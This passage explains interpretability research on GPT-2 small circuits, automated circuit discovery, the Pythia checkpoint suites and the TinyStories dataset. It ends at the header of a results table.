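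The corrupted prompts used three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", which kept the grammar but left no right answer. Wang and colleagues also computed the averages for mean ablation over corrupted prompts with the same template. Every original prompt contains a repeated name, so averaging over those prompts would have preserved that information and removed too little.

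Ordinary patching shows that a head matters but not which later components use its output, because the change spreads to everything downstream. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate one connection, from a sending head to a receiver such as the queries of a later head:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the corrupted prompt, saving all activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the corrupted run and every other head fixed at its original output. Let the MLP layers recompute, and record what the receiver would now compute.
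3. Run the original prompt once more, overwrite only the receiver with the recorded value, and let everything after it respond.

The drop in logit difference in the last run measures how much the direct connection matters. Wang and colleagues averaged this drop over more than 200 pairs of prompts. They tested connections to the logits first, then worked backwards.

Only a few heads had a large direct effect on the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference. At the last position, these heads attend mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy what they attend to. Wang and colleagues computed what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. For these three heads, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95 percent of the time, compared with under 20 percent for an average head. Wang and colleagues called them name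 mover heads. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names but lower their logits, and patching them raised the logit difference.

The next step was to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Path patching into their queries picked out four heads in layers 7 and 8, which Wang and colleagues called S-inhibition heads, S being the repeated subject, "John". These heads attend from the last position to the second "John", and what they write there steers the name movers away from the first one. They write two kinds of information, which name to avoid and which position to avoid. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from prompts in which one or both were wrong. The results nearly fitted a simple formula:

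logit difference ≈ 2.31 × *position* + 0.99 × *name*

Here *position* is 1 if the position information is right and −1 if it is reversed, and *name* is 1 for the right name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the opposite name. When both were reversed, the measured difference was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

The position information comes from heads that act at the second "John". Duplicate token heads attend from there to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the token after the first "John", by the same mechanism as in the two-layer toy models. In GPT-2 small, though, the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output mainly to identify a position in the sentence. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the output encodes that position.

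They also removed all three name movers at once to check for similar heads they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads that had contributed little before now promoted the correct name. They kept the eight strongest as backup name movers, a number they said was arbitrary. They guessed that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one part.

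| Class | Heads | Job on this prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | mark the token after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0 (0.10) | attend from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 (5.8, 5.9) | attend from the second "John" to the token after the first and pass on its position |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | carry this to the last position and turn the name movers away from "John" |
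| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | mostly copy names once the name movers are gone |

Accounts of the study differ on how many heads the circuit has. The total is 26, the number given in the abstract and confirmed head by head in the appendix. The main text lists only 23 because it omits the three in brackets, which have less clear attention patterns and which Wang and colleagues called "fuzzy".

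### Three tests and their results

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the 26 heads account for the behaviour. To measure **faithfulness**, they mean-ablated every attention head outside the circuit. The logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, which is the source of the often quoted figure of 87 percent. A score like this can't show that a circuit is the right one, however, because a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the negative, backup and fuzzy ones, scored better, coming within 0.1 of the full model.

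The test for **completeness** removes the same set of heads from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the performance of the two should fall together. It did for random sets and for whole classes of heads, where the 26-head circuit clearly did better than the 13-head one. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the sets that would drive the circuit and the model furthest apart, adding one head at a time, they found some that left a gap of as much as 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. Both circuits did about equally badly on this test. The sets mixed heads from several classes, so it was hard to tell from them what was missing.

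**Minimality** requires every head in the circuit to affect the circuit's performance in at least one situation, for instance after other heads of its class have been removed. All 26 heads met this criterion, but the weakest changed the logit difference by only about 1 percent.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design prompts that would cause errors. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting which name occurs twice, repeating the other name should make it less accurate. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the share of prompts on which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one rose from 0.7 to 23 percent. An extra sentence about John, the name that already occurred twice, had no such effect. They acknowledged that someone could have thought of this without knowing the circuit.

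The circuit contains no MLP layers because Wang and colleagues left all of them active throughout. Removing any one MLP layer after the first had little effect, but removing all of them after the first reduced the logit difference to −1.1. The 26 heads therefore rely heavily on MLP computation that the circuit does not explain.

### Comparing years

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) applied path patching to a task that depends on MLP layers. Given the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small assigns high probabilities to two-digit endings above 32 and low probabilities to the rest. The paper scored the model by subtracting the total probability of invalid endings from that of valid ones, and the score averaged 81.7 percent over 10,000 prompts.

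The tokenizer limited which years the prompts could use. "1700" is a single token in ordinary text, so the model would never have seen "17" followed by "00". The prompts therefore had to exclude round centuries and every other year that forms one token. In the corrupted prompts, the starting year was changed to end in 01, which makes nearly every ending valid, so a component that reads the corrupted year also promotes endings that are too early for the original year.

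In the first stage of the circuit, seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 attend to the starting year and copy it to the last position. One of them, head 5.5, is also an induction head in the John-and-Mary circuit. In the second stage, MLP layers 8 to 11 turn the starting year into a preference for later ones. Layers 9 and 10 raise all the years above it, layer 11 raises roughly the next 50, and layer 8 acts mostly through the other three layers. When the circuit's connections received the true year and the rest of the model received 01, the score was 72.7 percent, or 89.5 percent of the original. When the inputs were swapped, it fell to −36.6 percent.

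Hanna and colleagues also looked inside MLP layer 10. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so it always favours the same years, more or less strongly. The correct years depend on the starting year, so no single neuron can do the comparison. The ten most important of the layer's 3,072 neurons came close to doing it when added together. The layers' inputs arranged the starting years in numerical order along a curve, but removing that arrangement hardly changed the model's performance, so Hanna and colleagues couldn't show that the model uses it.

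This study also tested whether the circuit works outside its template, which few others did at the time. The same circuit recovered 98.8 percent of performance on prompts about something that started in one year and ended in another, and 88.9 percent on price ranges. On a plain list of rising years it recovered only 67.8 percent, and adding one MLP layer and two heads raised that to 90.3 percent. The same components also led GPT-2 small to predict a later year when the prompt gave the year something *ended* and called for the year it started, which should be earlier. For "17YY is smaller than 17", with YY a two-digit year, the model always repeated YY and used entirely different heads and MLP layers. Hanna and colleagues concluded that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorised answers and real arithmetic.

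### A head that lowers copied words

A component whose behavior looks odd on one task can make sense when studied on ordinary text. Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers help the model hedge its predictions. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) tested this on one of them, head 10.7, using OpenWebText, and found that the head mainly lowers the probability of words the model is about to repeat. In "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

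Part of the evidence comes directly from the weights, much as in the attention-only models. McDougall and colleagues built the head's two tables over pairs of tokens, using the output of the first MLP layer in place of the token embedding. In the OV table, 84.7 percent of tokens have their own entry among the ten most negative in their column, so attending to a word usually lowers the model's prediction of that word. For the QK table, they used the vector that *predicts* a word as the query. For 95.7 percent of the vocabulary, the strongest match is the same word earlier in the text. Using the word's ordinary representation as the query matched words to themselves much less well. The head therefore attends to earlier occurrences of words the model is predicting, not just of the current word.

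They then removed everything else the head does. They kept its attention only to the 5 percent of earlier tokens the model was predicting most strongly, and kept only the part of its output that lowered those tokens. The share of the head's effect that survived is

1 − *D*(copy suppression only) / *D*(head removed)

where *D* measures how far the model's predictions move from their original values (the KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes). The result was 76.9 percent. This covers the head's direct effect on the output over ordinary text, not one template, so it is a broader claim than any in the John-and-Mary study. The account doesn't predict how strongly the head will act in a given sentence, however.

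The finding also explains part of the repair that Wang and colleagues had observed. Without the name movers, nothing predicts the name early, so the negative heads have nothing to suppress and no longer lower the right answer's score. In the John-and-Mary task, this accounts for 39 percent of the recovery. Backup heads that begin to copy the name account for much of the rest. McDougall and colleagues also found evidence of copy suppression in models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole reason for the repair.

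### Automating the search

Each of these circuits took researchers a long series of patching experiments. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) automated these experiments with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph in which each edge carries one component's output to another's input. ACDC starts at the logits and works back towards the input, replacing one edge at a time with its value on a corrupted prompt. If the KL divergence from the full model rises by less than a threshold, the edge stays corrupted. Otherwise it remains in the circuit. A person still has to choose the task, the prompts, the corruption and the threshold, and work out what the surviving components do.

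On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. Hanna and colleagues had already found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five component types in their circuit. On the John-and-Mary task, with a suitable threshold, ACDC recovered only heads that Wang and colleagues had listed, in three connected layers that were enough to solve the task. But it usually missed the negative heads, which lower the right answer's logit. Removing one of these heads raises the logit difference, so ACDC discards it when set to preserve the logit difference. Even when ACDC used KL divergence instead, it kept these heads only at very small thresholds.

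Conmy and colleagues used AUC to compare the edges that ACDC found at many thresholds with the circuits researchers had identified by hand. An AUC of 1 means the method separates the circuit's edges perfectly from all others, and guessing would score 0.5. The table shows how the score depends on what replaces a removed activation and on what the algorithm is set to preserve. The docstring circuit comes from the four-layer attention-only model.

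| Task | Corrupted activations, KL divergence | Zeros, KL divergence | Corrupted activations, task's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.906 | 0.972 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.701 | 0.461 |
| John and Mary | 0.869 | 0.539 | 0.589 |

When ACDC replaced activations with zeros instead of corrupted activations, it did little better than guessing on the John-and-Mary task. It did as badly there when it optimised the task's own score, and worse than guessing on the greater-than task. The hand-made circuits used to score ACDC are also imperfect. Conmy and colleagues expected that some of the 1,041 edges in the John-and-Mary circuit were unnecessary and that some important ones were missing. Several people also worked on more than one of these studies. Conmy co-wrote the John-and-Mary and copy suppression papers, and Variengien co-wrote the John-and-Mary and greater-than papers,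 so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated groups would be.

### Other seeds and other sentences

All of these results come from the one copy of GPT-2 small that OpenAI released. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds to see which parts of a model depend on its starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and measured how closely each neuron's activations matched those of every neuron in the other models. Only 1 to 5 percent of neurons were universal, meaning that a neuron in another model responded consistently to the same inputs. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, which has 36,864 neurons, that would be about 370 to 1,840.

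The universal neurons were unusually easy to interpret, and most belonged to one of a few families. Some switch off particular attention heads, some make the model more or less certain about the next token, whatever it is, and others raise or lower the probability of a whole set of possible next tokens. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked five retrained models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became more common, especially in the deeper layers, and more than 80 percent stayed universal from one checkpoint to later ones. Removing them raised the loss significantly.

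These studies matched single neurons, not heads or circuits. Two models could do the same computation with differently arranged neurons, so a low percentage of matches doesn't mean that GPT-2 trained from another seed would solve the John-and-Mary task differently. But the ten neurons that nearly compute greater-than in MLP layer 10 probably have no exact counterparts in such a model, even if it compares years in much the same way.

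A second question is whether a model always solves a task in the same way. Wang and colleagues chose 15 similar templates and looked for one circuit that fitted them all. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found circuits automatically for several versions of the same task. They varied the number of people, switched from active to passive sentences, or replaced names with single letters, and tested each circuit on the prompts for the other versions. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it did worse than the circuit found for that version by more than the measurement noise. In GPT-2 small, they compared seven pairs of versions of the John-and-Mary task. In six pairs only one of the two circuits transferred, and in the seventh neither did. They saw similar patterns in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

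When a circuit transfers in only one direction, the reason may be that the circuit for the harder version of the task contains everything the easier version needs. The pair in which neither circuit transferred is stronger evidence that GPT-2 small has more than one way to do the task.

Rai, Geva and Yao also showed why the usual workflow would not detect this. They mixed prompts from two unrelated tasks in equal parts and searched for a single circuit. The result was about as faithful on each task as a circuit found for that task alone, and nearly all its edges came from one or the other of those separate circuits. A circuit with a high faithfulness score can therefore combine two distinct mechanisms. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that ablating a circuit shows how that particular ablation changes the output on the prompts tested, but doesn't show that the behaviour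 is located only there.

Not every task splits up in this way. Rai, Geva and Yao also tested GPT-2 small on continuing a repeated sequence, a task researchers often use to study induction heads. They compared three pairs of versions of this task, and in all three, the circuit for each version also worked on the other version's prompts.

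## Tracking mechanisms through training with Pythia

Nobody can tell when GPT-2's name mover heads formed or what text the model had been trained on by then. Answering such questions requires checkpoints saved during training, the training text in the order it was used, and models of several sizes built the same way. EleutherAI designed the Pythia suite to provide all three.

### What earlier suites lacked

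Before training Pythia, EleutherAI checked six existing model suites against its requirements. The table gives the main results of that comparison, from the *Pythia* paper. Each checkpoint count is for the suite's model with the fewest public checkpoints.

| Suite | Models | Parameters | Checkpoints | Main shortcoming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 124M to 1.5B | 1 | unreleased training text |
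| GPT-3 | 4 | about 350M to 175B | 1 | access only through a paid interface |
| GPT-Neo | 6 | 125M to 20B | 30 | code, tokenizer and data order differ between models |
| OPT | 9 | 125M to 175B | 2 | unreleased training text |
| T5 | 5 | 60M to 11B | 1 | no intermediate checkpoints |
| BLOOM | 5 | 560M to 176B | 8 | training text available only on application |
| Pythia | 8 | 70M to 12B | 154 | one seed per size |

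Researchers had often treated the GPT-Neo models as a consistent suite, even though they weren't one. BLOOM was closer to one, but when a training run diverged, its developers rewound it and skipped the text that had caused the divergence. The BLOOM models were therefore trained on slightly different text, and nobody documented the differences.

### One recipe at eight sizes

EleutherAI trained each Pythia size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. Each training step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, so the full 143,000 steps used about 300 billion tokens. The full Pile has 334 billion tokens, so the models trained on it may not have covered all of it. The deduplicated copy has 207 billion tokens, so the models trained on it started a second pass at around step 99,000.

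Within each version, all eight sizes were trained on the same text in the same order. EleutherAI also released a tool that rebuilds this order, so a researcher can list the exact text a model was trained on at any step. If the 160M and 12B models from the same version differ at step 20,000, differences in training data can't be the reason.

To keep training consistent across model sizes, EleutherAI trained the small models with batches four to eight times larger than usual, against common advice, and found no problems. It also retrained the entire suite because, in a preliminary release, three sizes had used larger batches and the two largest models had followed a different learning-rate schedule. The new weights replaced the old ones on 31 March 2023. EleutherAI had renamed the models that January to reflect their total parameter counts, so the 160M model appears as 125M in early papers.

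GPT-2 reuses its embedding table to produce logits, so in the notation of the attention-only models, *U* is the transpose of *E* and the table *UE* is symmetric. If "Barack" raises the logit of "Obama" along the direct path, "Obama" must therefore raise the logit of "Barack" by the same amount. EleutherAI gave Pythia separate matrices for embedding tokens and producing logits, partly because earlier work suggested that this makes interpretability easier.

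In each Pythia layer, the attention heads and the MLP read the same input, whereas in GPT-2 the MLP also reads what the heads in its own layer have just written. A GPT-2 circuit that passes from a head to the MLP of the same layer therefore can't have an exact counterpart in Pythia.

EleutherAI released the weights and checkpoints under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, including commercially. Training one model of each size took 136,070 hours on Nvidia A100 GPUs, including 72,300 for the 12B model. EleutherAI trained each size twice on each of two versions of the data, for a total of 544,280 hours, or 62 years on a single GPU. Stability AI provided the computing power. A small research group might have afforded the 1,030 hours needed for the 160M model, but few could have paid for the whole range of sizes.

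### Storing the checkpoints

Each model has 154 checkpoints. They are the random starting weights, ten early steps that double from 1 to 512, and every thousandth step up to 143,000. At 16 bits per weight, the 160M model takes 0.32 GB, so all its checkpoints together take

0.32 GB × 154 ≈ 49 GB

which fits on a laptop. A copy of the 12B model takes 24 GB, so its checkpoints take 3.7 TB. All eight sizes in one version of the data take about 7.6 TB.

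Running experiments on every checkpoint is a bigger obstacle than storing them. At a trillion operations a second, the 500-prompt sweep of every attention head would take about nine hours for all 154 checkpoints of the 160M model and sixteen months for those of the 12B model. Researchers therefore tend to choose either a very small model or a few checkpoints. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied the attention heads that help a model identify the intended meaning of an ambiguous word. It used all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-14M, a smaller model that EleutherAI added later, but only 20 of Pythia-410M.

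### Two checkpoints for the induction heads

Even 154 checkpoints leave gaps where mechanisms form quickly. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, cite earlier work that dates the appearance of induction heads to about 2.5 billion tokens. Suppose the whole process takes place between 2 and 5 billion tokens. Dividing by the number of tokens per step gives

2,000,000,000 / 2,097,152 ≈ 954

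5,000,000,000 / 2,097,152 ≈ 2,384

The only checkpoints between these steps are at 1,000 and 2,000, and the nearest ones on either side are at 512 and 3,000. They can show that a model has no induction heads at step 512 and has them at step 2,000, but they are too far apart to show whether the previous-token head appeared first or developed together with the induction head that reads from it. Van der Wal and colleagues also cite a study of circuits across Pythia's sizes in which several kinds of heads emerged between 2 and 10 billion tokens, a longer period that contains four checkpoints.

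The later checkpoints are close together in comparison. Between steps 100,000 and 143,000, when models change more slowly, there are 44 of them.

### What the date of a mechanism measures

Many studies date a capability by the first checkpoint whose outputs show it. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Learning to Read Out* that this date can be wrong early in training. A model's answers depend on the matrix *U*, which they call the readout and which also starts out random and has to be learned. The residual stream may therefore contain the information needed for an answer before the readout can turn it into the right logits.

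To separate the two, He and colleagues took the final stream vector from one checkpoint and decoded it with the readout from another. After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 preferred "is" to "are". Decoding the same vector with the finished model's readout gave "are". They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the stream directly. By step 512 in Pythia-6.9B, a probe could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance.

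The readouts of three Pythia models changed most between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1 percent of the way through training. The 2.5-billion-token mark for induction heads, at about step 1,190, falls within this period. A researcher who dates an induction head by its effect on the logits may therefore place its formation too late. Dating it by its attention pattern avoids this error, because attention weights don't pass through the readout.

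The readout swaps are weaker evidence than the probes. Applying the final readout to Pythia-1B's step-1,000 vectors raised its accuracy on verbs from 80.0 to 92.5 percent. When He and colleagues first rotated the final readout to align as closely as possible with the early one, accuracy dropped to 56.6 percent, so the gain depended on how the two matrices were oriented. The probes are also limited, because a classifier trained on the right labels can find information that the model never uses.

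He and colleagues also tested whether the readout's learning speed sets the timing. They trained three 31M-parameter models on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data, in Pythia's order, changing only the readout's learning rate. The readout's typical feature was strongest at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, at step 64 with the normal rate, and at step 32 with four times the normal rate. The final losses were within 0.06 of each other. They trained each model only once. The readout also makes up about 42 percent of these models' parameters, compared with about 10 percent in Pythia-1B, so the effect may be smaller in larger models.

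A checkpoint is also a poor substitute for a model trained on fewer tokens from start to finish. *EvoLM* (2025) compared checkpoints from a 160-billion-token run with models trained for only 20 or 40 billion tokens in total. At the same token count, the checkpoints did worse on both general tasks and mathematics. Training usually lowers the learning rate towards the end, and a checkpoint from the middle of a run hasn't been through that stage. So Pythia's checkpoint at step 9,000, after about 19 billion tokens, shows the state of a longer run at that point, not what a model would have learned from a full run of 19 billion tokens.

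### Does the order of the text affect memorisation?

EleutherAI published three case studies with the models that each relied on the known training text and its fixed order. The first tested whether a model memorises text better when it appears later in training. Some of the team expected this because the model has had less time to absorb recent text into its general representations.

They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They checked the first 64 tokens of every training sequence and counted the memorised ones in each batch of 512 sequences. If these are scattered at random with an average of λ per batch, the counts follow a Poisson distribution. The probability that a batch has *n* memorised passages is then

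P(*n*) = λⁿ e^(−λ) / *n*!

This formula fitted the counts for the 12B model very well on both versions of the data. EleutherAI concluded that text order has little effect on memorisation, so a developer can't protect a sensitive document by placing it at the start or end of training. They suggested placing it early anyway, so that the developer could notice if the model memorised it before training finished.

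The comparison pooled the counts from all batches. A strong trend over training would have produced too many batches with very high or very low counts, but a weak one could have gone unnoticed.

### Retraining with altered pronouns

In the second case study, EleutherAI retrained the deduplicated models with 70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B parameters from a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of training. They used the same text, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For the 1.4B model, they also did this over the last 63 billion tokens.

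They measured gender bias with two benchmarks. One, WinoBias, has sentences such as "The mover greeted the librarian and asked the librarian where the books were". They asked the model whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian" and scored how often it chose the stereotypical pronoun. The altered text lowered the score at every size, and the 6.9B model went from favouring stereotypes to going against them. Bias on the second benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, also fell, mostly in the larger models. The models' ability to predict the last word of a passage fell only slightly.

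Only the pronouns in the training text differed, so they must have caused the change, apart from any randomness in the computation. If the models had been trained on two unrelated datasets, many other differences could have explained it. But the WinoBias score doesn't measure how the model changed. If the test has as many stereotypically female jobs as male ones, a model that always chose "her" would score one half, the same as a model with no stereotypes. The CrowS-Pairs results also fluctuated during training, and EleutherAI left open whether the bias or the benchmark was unstable.

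### An effect that small models don't show

In the third case study, EleutherAI tested whether models are better at arithmetic with numbers that appear more often in their training data. After four worked examples, the model had to add or multiply two numbers, the first from 0 to 99 and the second from 1 to 50. For each checkpoint, EleutherAI counted how often the first number had appeared in the training data up to that point. The table shows the difference in multiplication accuracy, in percentage points, between the most common tenth of these first numbers and the least common tenth.

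| Step | 160M | 1.0B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

The *Pythia* paper describes this as a phase change after step 65,000 in models with 2.8 billion parameters or more. The figures support the claim about size, since the 1.0B model's gap stays at 8 to 13 points while those of the two larger models grow beyond 60. But the 2.8B model's gap had already grown from 12.6 to 33.6 points by step 39,000 and barely changed between then and step 65,000, so the figures don't support the date.

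The result also depends on the prompt. Without worked examples, the gap in the 2.8B model never exceeded 11 points, while in the 12B model it rose to 42. Small models may show no effect partly because they can hardly do arithmetic. In the addition task, models below 1 billion parameters did badly even with 16 examples, which leaves little room for a difference between common and rare numbers. Common numbers may also be easier to multiply, as 10 is, so the correlation doesn't prove that frequency causes the gap.

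A researcher who looked only at the 160M model would have concluded that how often a number appears in the training data hardly affects accuracy. Research on mechanisms carries the same risk, because a small model won't contain a circuit for a task it can't do.

### Ten seeds for the small models

EleutherAI trained each version of each model only once because it estimated that 25 seeds for the suite would cost about $10 million, or $400,000 a seed. Van der Wal and colleagues later added nine more seeds for each of the five sizes from 14M to 410M parameters. These 45 runs, which they named PolyPythias, have 154 checkpoints each, almost 7,000 in all. The seed changes both the starting weights and the order of the training text, so researchers can't tell from these runs which of the two caused a difference. They can still look up which text each run was trained on and when, using index files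 linked from EleutherAI's *pythia 410m seed8* model card.

Models of the same size usually reached similar accuracy whatever the seed, but they didn't answer the same questions correctly. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often two seeds chose the same answer with Cohen's κ:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

From about step 10,000 to the end of training, κ was around 0.5. With four possible answers and 25 percent chance agreement, this means two models agree on about 63 percent of the questions. At around step 1,000, κ was higher, about 0.7, which van der Wal and colleagues say is likely because all the models started out with the same wrong answers.

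Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes on the models' internal representations for seven language tasks, such as identifying parts of speech and finding which word a pronoun refers to. The probes' scores began to rise at about step 1,000 and had mostly levelled off by step 10,000. They followed almost the same course at every model size, with an average correlation of 0.99 between sizes. But the smaller models' accuracy on some benchmarks fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000, while the 410M model's did not. A small model can therefore follow a larger one closely early in training and diverge from it later.

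Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model, were outliers. Their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size, and their loss suddenly jumped during training. To look for earlier signs of trouble, Van der Wal and colleagues computed statistics for each checkpoint, such as the average size of the weights, and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. The normal runs went through the states in order. The two outliers entered the third state too early, never reached the fourth, and later fell back to an earlier state. They began to differ from the other runs long before their accuracy dropped.

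State models fitted to the 31M, 70M and 160M models could also identify the bad 410M runs, explaining 96 or 97 percent of the variation in final accuracy across the ten runs. But two of those runs were far worse than the rest, and a method only had to pick them out to score well. For the 160M models, which had no such failures, the same approach explained 3 percent. The approach also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to make a reliable prediction, which is too late to save much computing time.

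The outliers suggest that interpretability findings from a single run may not hold for other seeds. At 410M, two of the ten copies went wrong, and no one has comparable runs for the sizes from 1.0B to 12B. A researcher who finds an unusual attention head in Pythia-2.8B therefore can't check whether it would appear with another seed. At the smaller sizes, researchers have since used the extra seeds to test whether particular kinds of attention heads recur.

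### Other suites with checkpoints

Stanford's Mistral project, unrelated to the company Mistral AI, trained its own copies of GPT-2 small and medium with five seeds each. It saved about 600 checkpoints per run, four times as many as Pythia, but at only two model sizes. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used these models alongside Pythia to compare how different architectures develop during training.

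Suites with fewer checkpoints can force researchers to train their own models. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) used BLOOM because it was the only recent multilingual family with public checkpoints. Those checkpoints were too far apart to show training in detail, so the team also trained a model of about 257 million parameters on 16 languages. They saved it at steps that were powers of two, and then every 5,000 steps.

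The closest successor to Pythia is OLMo, a series of models from the Allen Institute for AI that comes with its training data and checkpoints. OLMo 2 has models of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, trained for longer than Pythia on newer data. The 7B model's pretraining ran to step 928,646, according to the checkpoint list in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026). That study used 11 Pythia checkpoints from before step 1,000, but its first OLMo 2 checkpoint was from step 1,000. OLMo 2 also has no models from 14M to 410M parameters, the sizes at which training new seeds and patching every checkpoint take the least compute.

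OLMo is the better choice for questions about more capable models. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) studied the order in which models acquire skills, using OLMo 2, OLMo 3, two 7B LLM360 models and three Pythia models. It left out the Pythia models below 410M because they performed too poorly. To treat all the model families alike, it used roughly one checkpoint per 20 billion tokens. That is about 9,500 steps in Pythia, so the first interval would include the formation of the induction heads and all of the change in the readout.

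Newer releases also include checkpoints from after pretraining. OLMo 2 7B has six intermediate checkpoints from the instruction tuning that turned it into an assistant. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active for each token, and released checkpoints from every major stage of training, including reinforcement learning. EleutherAI's Pythia models were only pretrained, so researchers can't use them to find out whether later training builds new circuits or adjusts existing ones.

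## Tiny models trained on simplified stories

Pythia's users can look up the text a model was trained on, but to change that text they have to train a new model. EleutherAI did this for its pronoun experiment, but most researchers can afford it only for very small models, which write poor English when trained on web text. *TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) notes that even models of about 125 million parameters, such as GPT-2 small, rarely produce more than a few coherent words. Eldan and Li, who worked at Microsoft Research, suspected that the breadth of the text was a bigger cause than the size of the network. Web text contains English grammar and everyday reasoning, but also facts about countless unrelated subjects, and a small model may not have room for them all. So they made a training set of stories for children of three or four, which kept the grammar and simple reasoning but covered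 a much narrower range of subjects.

### Generating the stories

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories. When Eldan and Li only asked for stories in simple words, the results were very repetitive, even at settings that make a model's choices more random. They therefore compiled a list of about 1,500 basic nouns, verbs and adjectives, and required each story to use one of each, chosen at random. An even split among the three types would allow 500³, or 125 million, combinations. They also required randomly chosen features, such as a dialogue, a plot twist, a bad ending or a moral. One prompt asked for "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", with a dialogue and a bad ending. GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl named Lily who decorates her room in an ancient house until the thunder brings the roof down on the decorations.

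A second version, TinyStories-Instruct, precedes each story with instructions randomly selected from four kinds: words to include, a sentence to include, story features, and a short summary.

Eldan and Li trained transformers of many shapes on this text. They released models with about 1, 3, 9, 28 and 33 million parameters, excluding embeddings, and others with only one or two layers. Training usually took less than a day on a single GPU, and at most 30 hours. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) point out in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* that the models' names leave out the embedding parameters, and that the model called 33M has 68 million parameters in all. By comparison, GPT-2 small has 85 million without its embeddings.

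### Sample completions and scores

Eldan and Li gave the same story openings to their models and to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. In one opening, Jane tastes Tom's soup and makes a face. In GPT-2 XL's continuation, Tom replies, "Your soup has to be fresh like your daughter." In the continuation from their 28-million-parameter model, Jane says the soup is too bitter, and Tom apologises and finds her some bread and cheese. The table shows shorter examples.

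| Prompt, shortened | 1M, 8 layers | 21M, 1 layer | 33M, 4 layers | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice asks her mother whether cows can fly | "Yes, let's go!" | "Yes!" | "No, they can't fly" | "I suppose not, but the cows are allowed to fly" |
| Tom asks what language people speak in France | "That sounds like fun, Tom" | "It's called Spanish" | "They speak French" | "In France they speak French" |
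| Lily likes cats and dogs, her mom refuses a dog, so she asks | her mom | her mom again | her dad for a cat | her dad, who gets her a Chihuahua |
| Alice has an apple and a carrot in her bag, gives away the apple, then takes | it home | out the apple | out the carrot | the carrot |

The small models don't do better on every prompt. GPT-2 XL does well on the prompts about France and the carrot, while the 28M-parameter model answered that people in France speak English.

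To compare models more systematically, Eldan and Li wrote about 50 story openings, most of which break off mid-sentence. Each model completed every opening ten times, and GPT-4 graded the completions out of ten as if a student had written them. For the instruction-following scores, GPT-4 graded stories that models wrote from instructions. In the next table, width is the length of the residual stream vector.

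| Model | Width | Layers | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity | Following instructions |
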